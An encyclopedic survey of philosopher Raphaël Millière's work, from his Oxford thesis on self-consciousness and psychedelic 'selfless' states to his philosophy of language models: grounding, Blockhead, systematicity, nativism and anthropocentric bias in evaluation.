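# Raphaël Millière: career and main work, from self-consciousness to the philosophy of AI

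## Education and the Oxford doctorate on self-consciousness, to 2020

Raphaël Millière is a philosopher who works on artificial intelligence, cognitive science and the mind. According to the dates on the University of Oxford's page *Raphaël Millière*, he was a doctoral student at Oxford from 2015 to 2020, a Presidential Scholar at Columbia University in New York from 2020 to 2023, and a lecturer in the philosophy of AI at Macquarie University in Sydney from 2023 to 2025. Since 2025 he has been an associate professor at Oxford and a tutorial fellow of Jesus College. His doctorate was about self-consciousness, and most of his publications since 2023 are about language models.

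A language model is a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable numerical settings, that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the settings to make the right continuation of a passage more likely. A network with only this training continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to be helpful, so developers usually add preference fine-tuning, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. On the *Research Topics* page of his website, Millière describes this as the main method for making models helpful, harmless and honest. Because nobody writes the trained settings by hand, it is hard to know how a model arrives at its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out, often by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output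 changes as a hypothesis predicts.

The doctorate is about human experience and covers none of this. Millière studied in Paris before he came to Oxford. His profile at Ertegun House, home of an Oxford scholarship programme in the humanities, lists an undergraduate degree from the Sorbonne, jointly with the École Normale Supérieure, and a master's from the Institut Jean Nicod. In 2016, early in the doctorate, he co-founded ALIUS, an interdisciplinary research group on altered states of consciousness. The earliest publication he lists, from the same year, is about the Polish philosopher Roman Ingarden's attempt to settle whether an external world exists by mapping the possible positions and ruling them out one at a time. Throughout the thesis, Millière also splits claims into their different versions and tests each separately.

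Martin Davies was Millière's main supervisor, with Dan Zahavi and Philipp Koralus as secondary supervisors. Zahavi, who hosted him at the Center for Subjectivity Research in Copenhagen, is one of the best-known defenders of the idea that Millière argues against in his thesis. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger also shaped the work by encouraging Millière to study how drugs and meditation affect self-consciousness, as did the neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris, who brought him into collaboration with the psychedelic research centre at Imperial College London.

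### The constitutive claim

Many philosophers hold that every conscious experience necessarily involves self-consciousness, which Millière (2019) calls the constitutive claim in *Self in Mind*. Zahavi finds it obviously true and Metzinger finds it clearly false, so Millière sets intuition aside and starts by saying what consciousness is.

He takes over Thomas Nagel's formula that a mental state is conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. On Millière's reading, this means that the state makes some contribution to the subject's experience as a whole. Several modest claims follow. Every experience has a subject, and only one; pains do not float free and two people cannot share one. Someone who is tasting orange juice can justifiably believe that she is tasting it, and in most cases can know it. (He says "most" because of an argument by Timothy Williamson. A person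 who warms up very slowly between dawn and noon will at some moment only just feel cold. She believes truly that she feels cold, but a millisecond later the same belief would be false, so it is too fragile to count as knowledge.)

"Self-consciousness" can mean two things, and each gives its own version of the constitutive claim:

- **Consciousness of one's experience.** Necessarily, a subject's mental state is conscious if and only if the subject is conscious of that state.
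- **Consciousness of oneself.** Necessarily, a subject is conscious if and only if she is conscious of herself. Most philosophers add "as herself", to exclude accidents such as seeing a man in a hallway mirror without realising that the man is you.

Both versions have a deflationary reading and an inflationary one. On the deflationary reading, the claim only repeats the modest points above, that every experience is somebody's and that there is something it is like for that person to have it. Millière accepts this but objects to the label, because "self-conscious" then means little more than "conscious" while suggesting something stronger. On the inflationary reading, the claim adds an ingredient to the feel of every experience, beyond those modest points. He finds no adequate support for this addition.

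One argument for the ingredient, which Millière takes from Daniel Stoljar's discussion, depends on the word "for". A state is conscious only if there is something it is like *for* the subject to be in it. There can be something it is like *for* her only if she is aware of the state. So every conscious state is one that its subject is aware of. Following Stoljar, Millière replies by restating the first premise without "for the subject", as the claim that a conscious state contributes to the subject's experience. The argument then needs the premise that a state can contribute to her experience only if she is aware of it, and only someone who already believes the conclusion will grant that.

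He also warns that, although all experiences feel like something, this common property is not one more feeling inside each of them. Similarly, red things and yellow things are all coloured, but being coloured is not an extra hue alongside the red or the yellow.

These arguments shift the burden of proof to defenders of the inflationary claim, but they do not show that it is false. Millière says explicitly that such a claim may be true, though it needs its own motivation. How far the arguments count against an opponent depends on which reading the opponent intends. Millière treats Zahavi's version as a minimal claim and Uriah Kriegel's as a substantive one. His disagreement with Zahavi, who supervised him, is therefore to a fair extent about wording, while Kriegel still needs to give an argument for his claim.

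### Three ways of being conscious of oneself

In the second half of the thesis, Millière draws on psychology and neuroscience to defend three distinct ways of being conscious of oneself as oneself. Cognitive self-consciousness is thinking about oneself, and it is the only one of the three that requires a concept of self. Bodily self-consciousness comes with feeling a sensation in a part of one's body. Someone who feels an itch in their ankle, for example, is ordinarily also conscious of themselves as the one whose ankle it is. Spatial self-consciousness comes with perceiving the world from a particular place, because the point from which things look near or far, left or right, normally seems to be one's own location.

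He uses this to support a weaker claim than the constitutive one. Ordinary human experience usually involves a sense of self, but only contingently. It does so mainly because perception so often locates us in space and, to a lesser extent, because we feel our bodies.

Millière finds no single scale on which to rank the three forms of self-consciousness. His 2019 journal article *Are There Degrees of Self-Consciousness?* describes someone who sees a table in front of her, feels that her legs are crossed and thinks "my legs are crossed", and so is conscious of herself in all three ways at once. He also rejects what he calls the scaffolding model, on which the more sophisticated forms can occur only when the more basic ones are present. His view had changed by then, as his abstracts of two earlier papers show. In 2017 he described drug-induced ego dissolution, a loss of the sense of self, as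 the breakdown of one basic, bodily experience of being a self. A 2018 review of psychedelics and meditation, which he wrote with Carhart-Harris and three others, treats "self-loss" as a name for several different experiences.

### Selfless states

If the forms of self-consciousness can occur separately, perhaps they can also all be absent at once. The thesis raises this possibility but leaves it open. Millière took it up in a 2020 special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* that he edited with Metzinger. Their introduction, *Radical disruptions of self-consciousness* (Millière and Metzinger, 2020), traces the opposite conviction back to William James, who thought that he was always more or less aware of himself, whatever else he was thinking of. They grant that this intuition is attractive but doubt that arguments and evidence for it are easy to find.

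In *The varieties of selflessness* (2020), Millière extends the three forms to six and looks, for each one, for a state of consciousness that plausibly lacks it.

| Form of self-consciousness | What it is | A state that plausibly lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive self-consciousness | Thinking of oneself as oneself | Concentrating on an equation |
| Spatial self-consciousness | Being conscious of one's location as one's own | A deafblind woman relaxing in a bath, who loses all sense of where she is |
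| Sense of bodily ownership | Being conscious of one's body as one's own | Dreams in which the dreamer has no body |
| Sense of bodily agency | Being conscious of one's bodily actions as one's own | Complete paralysis |
| Sense of mental ownership | Being conscious of one's mental states as one's own | Depersonalisation, in which a pain can seem to belong to someone else |
| Sense of mental agency | Being conscious of one's mental actions as one's own | Thoughts that pop up unbidden |

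He is more cautious here than in the thesis. He does not assume that any of the six exists as a distinct feeling, and asks only whether any of them is necessary for consciousness. If he reads the cases in the table correctly, they show that no single one is. They do not rule out the weaker view that a conscious person always has at least one of the six. To refute that view, Millière needs a case of a totally selfless state, in which all six are missing at once.

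His best candidate is the peak of an experience with 5-MeO-DMT, a psychedelic that occurs in the toxin of the toad *Bufo alvarius*. Its effects are very intense and last 10 to 20 minutes when people snort it. Much of his evidence comes from Erowid, an online database where users describe their drug experiences, and he goes through the six forms in turn:

1. **Cognitive self-consciousness.** Users report that they could not think at all, so they can hardly have been thinking about themselves.
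2. **Spatial self-consciousness.** In an online survey of 515 people, 95% reported some loss of their usual sense of space and 88% some loss of their usual awareness of where they were.
3. **Bodily ownership and bodily agency.** Several users lost all feeling of having a body. Without any experience of a body, there is nothing to feel as one's own body or one's own movement.
4. **Mental agency.** Users describe complete passivity and advise others to surrender to the drug.
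5. **Mental ownership.** Millière finds this one the hardest to assess. He reasons that to feel an experience as mine I must be able to tell myself apart from it, and he quotes a user who wrote: "There was no self, nothing to separate me from the sensation."

The evidence is weaker for the later items on the list. Users speak directly about thought, space and the body, but Millière partly infers the absence of mental agency and mental ownership from other things they say. Most of the reports bear on only one or two of the six forms, so the totally selfless state is to some extent a composite of different people's experiences. He considers the possibility that the forms vanish one after another and never all at once, but rejects it as implausible given the reports, without much further argument. Someone who has lost her *usual* sense of space may also still have an unusual one. Millière himself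 calls the evidence anecdotal and asks for interviews and questionnaires under controlled conditions. He considers his two other candidates, deep meditation and lucid episodes in dreamless sleep, even more tentative. The case for partly selfless states seems solid by comparison.

Zahavi and Kriegel reply that even in these states people remain aware of their experience. Millière can accept this, because a person might be aware of her experience without being aware of herself, and by his definition that state is selfless. But if he does, the drug reports count only against the claim that consciousness requires consciousness of oneself. He then has to answer the claim that it requires consciousness of one's experience by argument alone.

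### What a brain recording can add

Millière also took part in laboratory work on a related drug, DMT. Timmermann, Roseman and colleagues (2019), in *Neural correlates of the DMT experience assessed with multivariate EEG*, recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp while the drug took effect. Millière is fourth of the sixteen authors and Carhart-Harris is last. Thirteen participants, six women and seven men, received DMT intravenously, and the team compared the recordings with placebo. DMT markedly reduced the power of alpha and beta rhythms and made the signal more diverse, which roughly means less repetitive. Slower delta and theta rhythms emerged around the peak of the experience and correlated with it, especially with what participants saw with their eyes closed. The team also plotted brain activity and reported experience, minute by minute, against the concentration of DMT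 in the blood.

The placebo comparison gives good reason to think that DMT caused these changes, and their timing ties them to changes in experience. But they are weak evidence about the self in particular, because DMT also alters vision, the sense of space and much else, and the clearest correlation was with imagery. A later brain-imaging study with 14 volunteers, *Dynamic medial parietal and hippocampal deactivations under DMT relate to sympathetic output*, is more relevant because it linked reduced activity in the hippocampus and the medial parietal cortex to alterations in the sense of time, space and self, though this too is a correlation with what people reported. Millière had already written in 2017 that such research might reveal what the brain needs to maintain a sense of self, but probably not what is minimally sufficient for one. Nor can any recording establish by itself that a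 person was conscious without being self-conscious. Researchers also have to ask the person, which they can usually do only afterwards.

### Remembering a selfless episode

This dependence on memory is open to an objection that Millière and Newen (2022), in *Selfless Memories*, call the Memory Challenge. The argument is that a person can accurately recall an experience as her own only if she was self-conscious while she had it. Since nobody is self-conscious in a selfless state, nobody can accurately recall one as her own, and every report of one is at least partly wrong. If so, selfless states might still occur, but we could never learn of them from testimony.

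The worry goes back to the Buddhist philosophers Dignāga and Dharmakīrti in the sixth century. Metzinger gave its sharpest modern statement in 2003, when he wrote that such reports involve a "performative self-contradiction", since the speaker denies something that the act of reporting presupposes. He too rejects the constitutive claim; he doubts only that first-person reports can refute it.

Albert Newen is a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, and the reply draws on a theory of memory that researchers there were developing. The paper was part of the work of a research group called "Constructing scenarios of the past" (Ruhr University Bochum 2022). On this theory, people partly construct what they remember. A cue brings back a sparse gist of the episode, the mind uses general knowledge to expand it into a full scenario, and the person then describes that scenario.

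The self can be part of what a person remembers, as when she recalls having felt located behind her own eyes. It can also be part of how she relates to the memory now, through the sense that the scene involved her and that the memory comes from her own experience. Millière and Newen argue that this sense is normally added afterwards, when the memory is constructed. This process can fail, as it did for a patient known as R.B. After a head injury, he could recall scenes from his earlier life in vivid detail and knew that he had been there, yet they felt as if they had happened to someone else. If a memory can lose this sense while its content stays intact, a memory of an episode experienced without a sense of self might gain it later. The added sense would be accurate, because the episode did happen to the person remembering it.

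They give two answers to critics who ask where the stamp comes from if nothing in the original episode supplied it. First, people can usually tell a memory from a daydream because they remember making the daydream up, and this check doesn't require the original experience to have contained a self. Second, memories of what came before and after the episode help place it in the person's life. For example, one psilocybin user described losing their ego a piece at a time, then a void, then the return of time, geometry and finally a "me".

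In a summary for the blog *Imperfect Cognitions*, Millière and Newen (2022) describe their case as a conditional one: if selfless episodes occur, then people should be able to remember and report them accurately. As a reply to the Memory Challenge this seems to me successful on its own terms—

it removes the supposed contradiction without assuming that any particular report is true. But constructive memory cuts both ways. If the gist is sparse, a faint sense of location or of a body could drop out of it, and the person would then sincerely report that there had been no self when there had been a little of one. Millière and Newen leave general doubts of this kind aside. They point out that careful interview methods reduce the risk of confabulation, and they ask opponents to explain why reports of selfless episodes should be less trustworthy than others.

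### The later work on self-consciousness

Millière kept working on these questions after he turned to AI. In a 2024 chapter on drug-induced body disownership, he argued that healthy people's reports of shifting between owning and disowning their bodies are tentative evidence that a feeling of ownership exists in ordinary life. He had stayed neutral on this point in 2020.

*Constitutive Self-Consciousness* returns to the first half of the thesis. The University of Oxford lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, on a page that also records Millière's 2025 appointment. He concentrates on the version that the drug reports could not test, the claim that consciousness requires consciousness of one's experience. His verdict is nearly the same as in 2019. He finds the claim plausible but badly named on the deflationary reading, and inadequately supported on the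 inflationary one, which he argues ultimately rests on contentious intuitions about what experience is like. He concludes that philosophers should abandon the constitutive claim. Barbieri (2025), however, in *What is pre‐reflective self‐consciousness an awareness of?*, defends the egological view, on which the self-consciousness in unreflective experience is an awareness of the self, and so reopens the version that Millière's paper mostly sets aside.

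## Columbia and the turn to language models, 2020 to 2023

Millière went to Columbia in 2020 as the Robert A. Burt Presidential Scholar in Society and Neuroscience, a three-year research post at the university's Center for Science and Society. He also became a lecturer in the philosophy department. His project, "The Self in Space", grew out of the part of his thesis on spatial self-consciousness. Columbia's fellowship page describes it as theoretical and empirical research on how people perceive themselves in virtual reality. Virtual reality suits the question because a headset can shift where someone seems to see the world from without moving their body. The page lists three Columbia professors with the project: the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, the psychologist Christopher Baldassano and the neuroscientist Daniel Wolpert.

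During the same three years, language models became his main subject, a change he described in a podcast interview, the Sentience Institute's *Raphaël Millière on large language models* (2023). Around 2015, for a side project during his doctorate, he began using word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. An algorithm sets the numbers according to which words appear near it in a large body of text. "Apple" and "pear" both often occur next to "juice", for example, so their vectors end up close together. Millière wanted the embeddings only as a tool, but he learned to train models himself and came to think that they raised philosophical questions. Philosophers had discussed neural networks in the 1990s but had mostly not kept up since. In the summer of 2020, as he was finishing his doctorate, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion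 adjustable settings, and he decided to focus mainly on this technology. Many philosophers of AI already worked on ethics, so he chose to study what the models can and cannot do, which he thought would also help with the ethics.

### GPT-3 and bullshit

Other philosophers also reacted quickly. *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues), a symposium published on the website Daily Nous in July 2020, collected first thoughts from nine of them. One, David Chalmers, wrote that the big question was whether GPT-3 could understand anything, since it never connected its words to perception and action.

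Millière took up the same gap that September in an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020). The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that aims to persuade without regard for truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, and it may well be. Millière called GPT-3 "an artificial bullshit engine". The comparison is loose, as he partly admits, because GPT-3 has no intention to persuade anybody. But it shares the bullshitter's indifference to truth, because it had learned to continue text plausibly and nothing in that training rewarded accuracy as such.

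He thought that machine-written text, besides being used for deliberate propaganda, could flood the internet with noise and lead people to dismiss each other's arguments by accusing one another of being computers. He also worried about student essays. With little effort and some selection among attempts, he had got GPT-3 to write a philosophical essay about itself that several colleagues thought could pass for a first-year undergraduate's.

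Millière also wrote in the essay that GPT-3's word embeddings lack "perceptual grounding". A child learns the word "dog" partly by seeing dogs, and he thought the lack of such experience explained why GPT-3 was unreliable on simple questions about how familiar objects look and behave. By 2023 he was arguing that a language model's word "dog" can refer to dogs even if the model has never perceived one, and that further training can tie a model's internal states to the truth.

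### The case against scaling maximalism

In his 2022 article *Deep Learning and Synthetic Media*, Millière extended his interest to images and sound made with neural networks. He also co-designed the "conceptual combination" task in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for measuring what language models can do. His task tests whether a model can understand new combinations of concepts, including made-up words. The BIG-bench team found that models improved with size but remained far below human level.

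People drew opposite lessons from results like these. Some thought that making models larger would be enough to reach general intelligence, a view known as scaling maximalism. Trazzi (2022) interviewed Millière about this view in *Raphaël Millière contra scaling maximalism*, part of a series of interviews with people who doubted that AI threatens human existence.

Supporters of the view often cited curves showing that a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow. Millière pointed out that these curves measure error at predicting text, which is at best a proxy for a fairly narrow kind of intelligence, so nobody can extend them to predict when a machine will match a person. He added that the claim was literally false of the systems that had persuaded people. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Imagen, the language model PaLM and the multi-purpose system Gato had all needed at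 least small design changes. Gato's engineers also had to find a way to turn button presses and joint movements into sequences that the network could process.

The argument from design changes seems the weaker of the two. A scaling maximalist can grant the changes and reply that size accounts for most of the gains in performance. Millière himself wrote in 2020 that GPT-3's surprising performance came from its size, without fundamental improvements in design.

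He also had doubts about generalisation. He borrowed the AI researcher François Chollet's distinction between handling new examples of a familiar task and handling situations that the designers never foresaw. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test of the broader ability is to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen, find the coffee maker and brew a good cup of coffee. GPT-3 could pick up some tasks from a few examples, but its training text was so large that a task such as arithmetic was hardly new to it. Image generators had a related problem with unusual combinations. *Raphael Milliere on Generalization and Scaling Maximalism*, which reproduces the interview, gives the example of a horse riding on an astronaut. A person can easily draw this, but the models of the time struggled, partly because of which things usually appeared together in their training data.

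Millière said that a system much like those of 2022, but far larger, would give him pause if it reached human level on the hardest tests then available, including Chollet's ARC puzzles and all of BIG-bench.

Models have since become far more capable. In 2026 Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, a philosopher at Umeå University in Sweden, wrote on the Brains Blog that developers now often give models images as well as text, connect them to tools, and rely more and more on fine-tuning. Progress therefore came from more than size, as Millière had argued, but the general approach went much further than his doubts in 2022 suggested it would.

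### The grounding problem, from symbols to vectors

In the 2023 interview, Millière complained that public debate swung between calling language models fancy autocomplete and calling them nearly human. He recommended examining their capacities one at a time. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Millière's main paper of the Columbia years, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) take up a very basic capacity. They ask whether anything inside a language model is about the world, or whether people merely read meaning into its output. They posted the paper in April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, revised it substantially in 2025, and published the final version in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026.

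The problem goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 asked readers to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of shapes the learner looks up leads only to other strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Harnad thought that the AI programs of the day were in this position. They manipulated symbols by rule, and any meaning the symbols had came from the people who read them. Language models compute with vectors, which training shapes to reflect how people use words, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this alone doesn't help. A model that learns only from text seems to connect numbers only to other numbers, as the dictionary reader connects shapes only to other shapes.

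The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the same point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never encountered coconuts or trees, so its messages about them seem to have meaning only for the people reading them. Bender and Koller thought that the octopus would eventually give itself away, for instance when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this prediction because language models were already giving plausible answers to such questions. They suppose that the castaways never notice, and ask only whether the octopus's messages have any meaning beyond what their readers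 give them.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
| --- | --- |
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the look of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in the conversation means by "dog" |
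| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects the word "dog" to actual dogs. The other four kinds connect one representation to another, without explaining how the second came to be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this objection to Harnad's solution of connecting symbols to sensory representations. A stored image of a dog needs a connection to dogs just as much as the word does. They allow an exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions.

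### How an internal state can be wrong

For an account of reference, the two authors turn to theories that philosophers developed mainly for animal minds. On these theories, an internal state represents something if it meets two conditions:

- **Information.** The state carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it.
- **Function.** Evolution or learning kept the state because it carried that information, which gives it the job of doing so.

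Their standard example is a group of neurons in the first visual area of the brain. These neurons fire when there is an edge in front of the animal, so their firing carries information about edges. Other parts of the brain use this information, for instance to find food, and natural selection preserved the neurons for that reason. Detecting edges is therefore their function. In the Kanizsa illusion, people see the outline of a triangle where nobody has drawn one, and some of these neurons may fire although there is no edge. If they do, they misrepresent what is there. Smoke from a stage machine doesn't misrepresent anything, because smoke doesn't have the function of signalling fire.

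Language models meet the information condition indirectly. The people who wrote the training text were dealing with the world, and this shaped what they wrote. For example, people tend to recount events in the order they happened. Humans often rely on indirect contact too. Hardly anyone has handled enriched uranium, yet people still refer to it when they talk about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as another link in this chain of testimony.

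They acknowledge that the function condition is harder. In pre-training, a model is first trained to predict text, and its success is measured against what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. Their main argument is that preference fine-tuning adds a standard outside the text. (Millière criticised the use of this kind of training as a safety measure in another 2023 preprint.) The 2025 version illustrates the argument with a model fine-tuned for factual accuracy alone.

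Suppose the model tends to name Sydney as the capital of Australia because that mistake is common in its training text. That answer may be a good prediction of what people write. People then compare pairs of answers for accuracy and prefer the ones that say Canberra. Fine-tuning on these preferences strengthens whatever internal states lead to the accurate answer. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, those states survive because they carry information about which city is the capital, and carrying that information becomes their function. If they later lead the model to answer "Sydney", they misrepresent the world, much as the neurons do in the illusion.

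The argument here differs from the one in the Nautilus essay. The GPT-3 of 2020 had learned only to predict text, whereas fine-tuning can reward a model for being accurate. The paper does not conclude that the model cares about truth or has any idea what truth is.

The argument seems weakest in its reliance on the raters. They can only reward what they believe to be true, so training might select states that track human opinion about Australia instead of Australia. The argument works only if the raters are right often enough, and for good enough reasons, that the facts help to explain which states training selects. This is easy to accept for capital cities, but harder for questions on which the raters are guessing.

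### Prediction alone, and the role of a body

In the 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière held that a model without fine-tuning could still acquire a temporary function from its instructions. For example, when someone gives a model a few colour words with their numerical codes and asks for the code of another colour, the right answer depends on the colour itself. GPT-3 did well at this task. They also reported evidence that models arrange colour words internally in roughly the way the colours are related, but they denied that such a resemblance is enough for reference, because one can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things.

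In 2025, Coelho Mollo and Millière added the bolder argument that pre-training alone may be enough in limited domains. The best cases are board games, where researchers trained networks only to predict legal moves from written records of games. They found that the networks encoded the position on the board in ways that causally affected the moves they produced. This is better evidence than a resemblance between the encoding and the board, because the network uses the encoded position, and training plausibly preserved the encoding because it helped with prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer the argument tentatively, and a board with fixed rules is still very different from dogs or elections.

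If these arguments work, a model needs neither a camera nor a body to refer to things. To show that having them isn't sufficient either, the 2023 version describes a hypothetical brain implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything a person perceives and does. A network that learned to predict millions of such recordings would have ample sensorimotor grounding. But it would have dealt only with recordings, and whether its states referred to anything would still depend on what training had selected them to do. Similarly, attaching a language model to a robot that a separate program steers doesn't give the model new powers of reference. By 2026 Coelho Mollo and Millière saw a more interesting case in robotic systems whose training combines perception, action and success, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. In these systems, training preserves some internal states because they help to bring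 about a result in the physical world.

### Replies from critics

Harnad was not persuaded. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, he agreed that most words can get their meaning through other words, but insisted that not all words can. He estimated that a person who has directly grounded about 1,000 words could learn the rest of the dictionary from definitions. Grounding those 1,000 requires the ability to recognise and handle the things they refer to. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could learn from what sighted people told her because she already had experience to build on.

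The uranium example doesn't fully answer this, since people who have never seen uranium have seen and touched many other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede in the 2026 post that a model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case. They hold that this difference affects how a model's states come to refer but doesn't settle whether they refer. Harnad also asks for more than they claim to provide, because he wants words to mean something *to* the model. They say explicitly that referential grounding does not amount to understanding.

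*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* raises an objection close to Bender and Koller's. It argues that the same words can express different things on different occasions, so a speaker's intentions must settle what they mean, and language models have no such intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière set communicative intentions aside as a separate matter. That is fair for internal states, their main concern, but less satisfying for the sentences a model produces, because they also say that these sentences inherit meaning from the internal states that cause them.

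In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agreed that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but maintained that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the Brains Blog post, asked what distinguishes a language model from a simple industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also select because they guide successful behaviour. On the two conditions above, a thermostat's sensor may well represent temperature. Accepting this makes it easier to accept that a language model's states also represent things, but it makes that claim less informative about the model than it first seemed.

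## Macquarie and the abilities of language models, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Millière moved to Sydney, where he became Lecturer in Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence at Macquarie University. His abstract for a book in preparation, *A Philosophical Introduction to LLMs* (large language models), lists the questions that occupied him there. They include whether the progress of language models undermines older criticisms of neural networks, whether it casts doubt on the idea that people are born with knowledge of grammar, and whether researchers can discover the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour.

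Millière first dealt with these questions at length in a two-part survey with Cameron Buckner, a philosopher then at the University of Houston who had written about how to compare animal and human minds fairly. The first part relates language models to older debates in philosophy. The second mostly covers newer issues, especially how to study the way models work internally.

### Block's lookup machine

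In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a conversation as well as any adult. A huge team of researchers had written down a good reply to everything a judge might ask, and the machine only looked the replies up. Philosophers now call it Blockhead, and most agree that it isn't intelligent. If they are right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

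*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) begins with the worry that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was a real-life Blockhead. Its training text probably included many exam questions and their answers. Neural networks can also memorise on a very large scale, as experimenters showed by training them on examples with random labels, where there was no rule to learn. A model that only recited its training text would deserve no more credit than a student who had found the answer key online. Millière and Buckner therefore treat the Blockhead view as a null hypothesis, to be kept until the evidence refutes it. Animal psychologists have long worked similarly, first trying to explain clever behaviour by reflexes or simple conditioning.

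Models also produce things that were not in their training text, which is evidence against the Blockhead view. In one study that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers showed GPT-4 a text-based computer game and asked it to program a new one about a different everyday task. The new game ran in 28% of cases, and in 57% when the model could use error messages to correct its code. There is also a theoretical reason to expect models to do more than look up stored text. The description "the prime numbers in order" takes less room to store than a long list of primes. Similarly, a network may predict text more efficiently if it encodes something about the world that the text describes.

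This seems enough to reject pure lookup. It doesn't show how far from lookup a given model is, because a system could also rely on a mix of shallow shortcuts. Millière and Buckner accept this and conclude that researchers have to examine a model's internal workings.

Millière and Buckner are equally critical of people who dismiss language models without examining them. Some critics argue that a model can't have a certain ability because it only predicts the next word or multiplies matrices. Millière and Buckner call this the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a set of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. The critic would have to show that nothing built from such operations could have the ability.

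### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a famous argument against neural networks in 1988. Human thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The classical explanation is that the mind combines separate symbols according to rules, much as a grammar combines words. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that this left neural networks with two options, both bad:

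- **The network has no such symbols and rules.** Then it can't account for the systematic character of thought.
- **The network does have them.** Then it is only one way of building a symbol system, and the theory of symbols does all the explaining.

Against the first option, Millière and Buckner cite tests such as SCAN, in which a network learns to turn commands like "jump twice" into sequences of actions and then must handle new combinations. Early networks did badly, but later ones reached good to perfect accuracy. Most of the later ones used the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They usually needed help, such as a modified design, extra training examples or practice on many related tasks. Millière and Buckner therefore call this only tentative evidence that a network can handle new combinations without built-in rules.

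They respond to the second option by arguing that a network might combine meanings systematically without being a symbol system. In a classical system, a complex symbol contains its parts as separate pieces, and these pieces cause the system's behavior. In a neural network, meaning is spread over many numbers that vary by degrees. What the network learns about one word can therefore carry over to similar words, which is hard to achieve with separate symbols. If networks work this way, they offer an explanation distinct from the classical one.

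Behaviour alone can't settle whether they do, as Millière and Buckner acknowledge, since a symbol system and a very different system could give the same answers. This weakens the dilemma without refuting it. Fodor and Pylyshyn had meant to show in advance that neural networks could not be interesting as models of thought. Millière and Buckner think this now depends on what researchers find inside the networks.

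### What models can tell linguists about grammar

*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024), a chapter for a handbook on the philosophy of linguistics, discusses Noam Chomsky's view that children are born with knowledge of grammar, known as nativism. According to the strong version of this view, nobody could learn the rules of syntax from examples alone, however many they had. Millière thinks language models pose a considerable challenge to the strong version, because they have no built-in grammar and still write grammatical sentences.

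The weaker version holds that what children hear is too little, or of the wrong kind, for them to work out the rules without innate help. Ordinary language models don't contradict this, because they are trained on far more words than any child hears. More relevant evidence comes from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on a small collection of texts that includes children's books and speech to children. The winning entries in the first round did better on a standard test of syntax than models trained on trillions of words.

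Nativists can reply that a small model's success doesn't show that children learn in the same way. No one has yet shown that a model without innate grammar can learn as efficiently as a child from the same input, either. Millière leaves this open. He proposes that linguists use models as artificial learners, controlling what the models are exposed to in ways that nobody could with a child.

### Performance and competence

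Chomsky also distinguished between competence, what a speaker knows about the language, and performance, what the speaker says. Tired people make grammatical mistakes without having forgotten their grammar. Sceptics about AI often use this distinction to explain away a model's good results, arguing that the model did well on the test but lacks the ability the test is supposed to measure. In the second part of the survey, Millière and Buckner (2024) point out that a model might also have an ability and still fail the test for it.

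Millière developed this idea with Charles Rathkopf, a philosopher at the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence without mentioning knowledge, so that the term doesn't assume that the machine has human traits. A system is competent at a task if it has the computational capacity to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions. They also describe two ways of judging models unfairly by human standards. The journal *Computational Linguistics* published the final version, Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in March 2026.

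They call the first bias *auxiliary oversight*. It is the assumption that if a model fails a test, it must lack the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is sensitive to English grammar. She can ask it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or she can check which one it treats as more probable. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods and found that models often did better on the second. The first also requires the skill of making explicit judgments about sentences, so a researcher who used only that method would underestimate the model's grasp of grammar.

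Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. In one study, people handled sentences with several clauses nested inside each other better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

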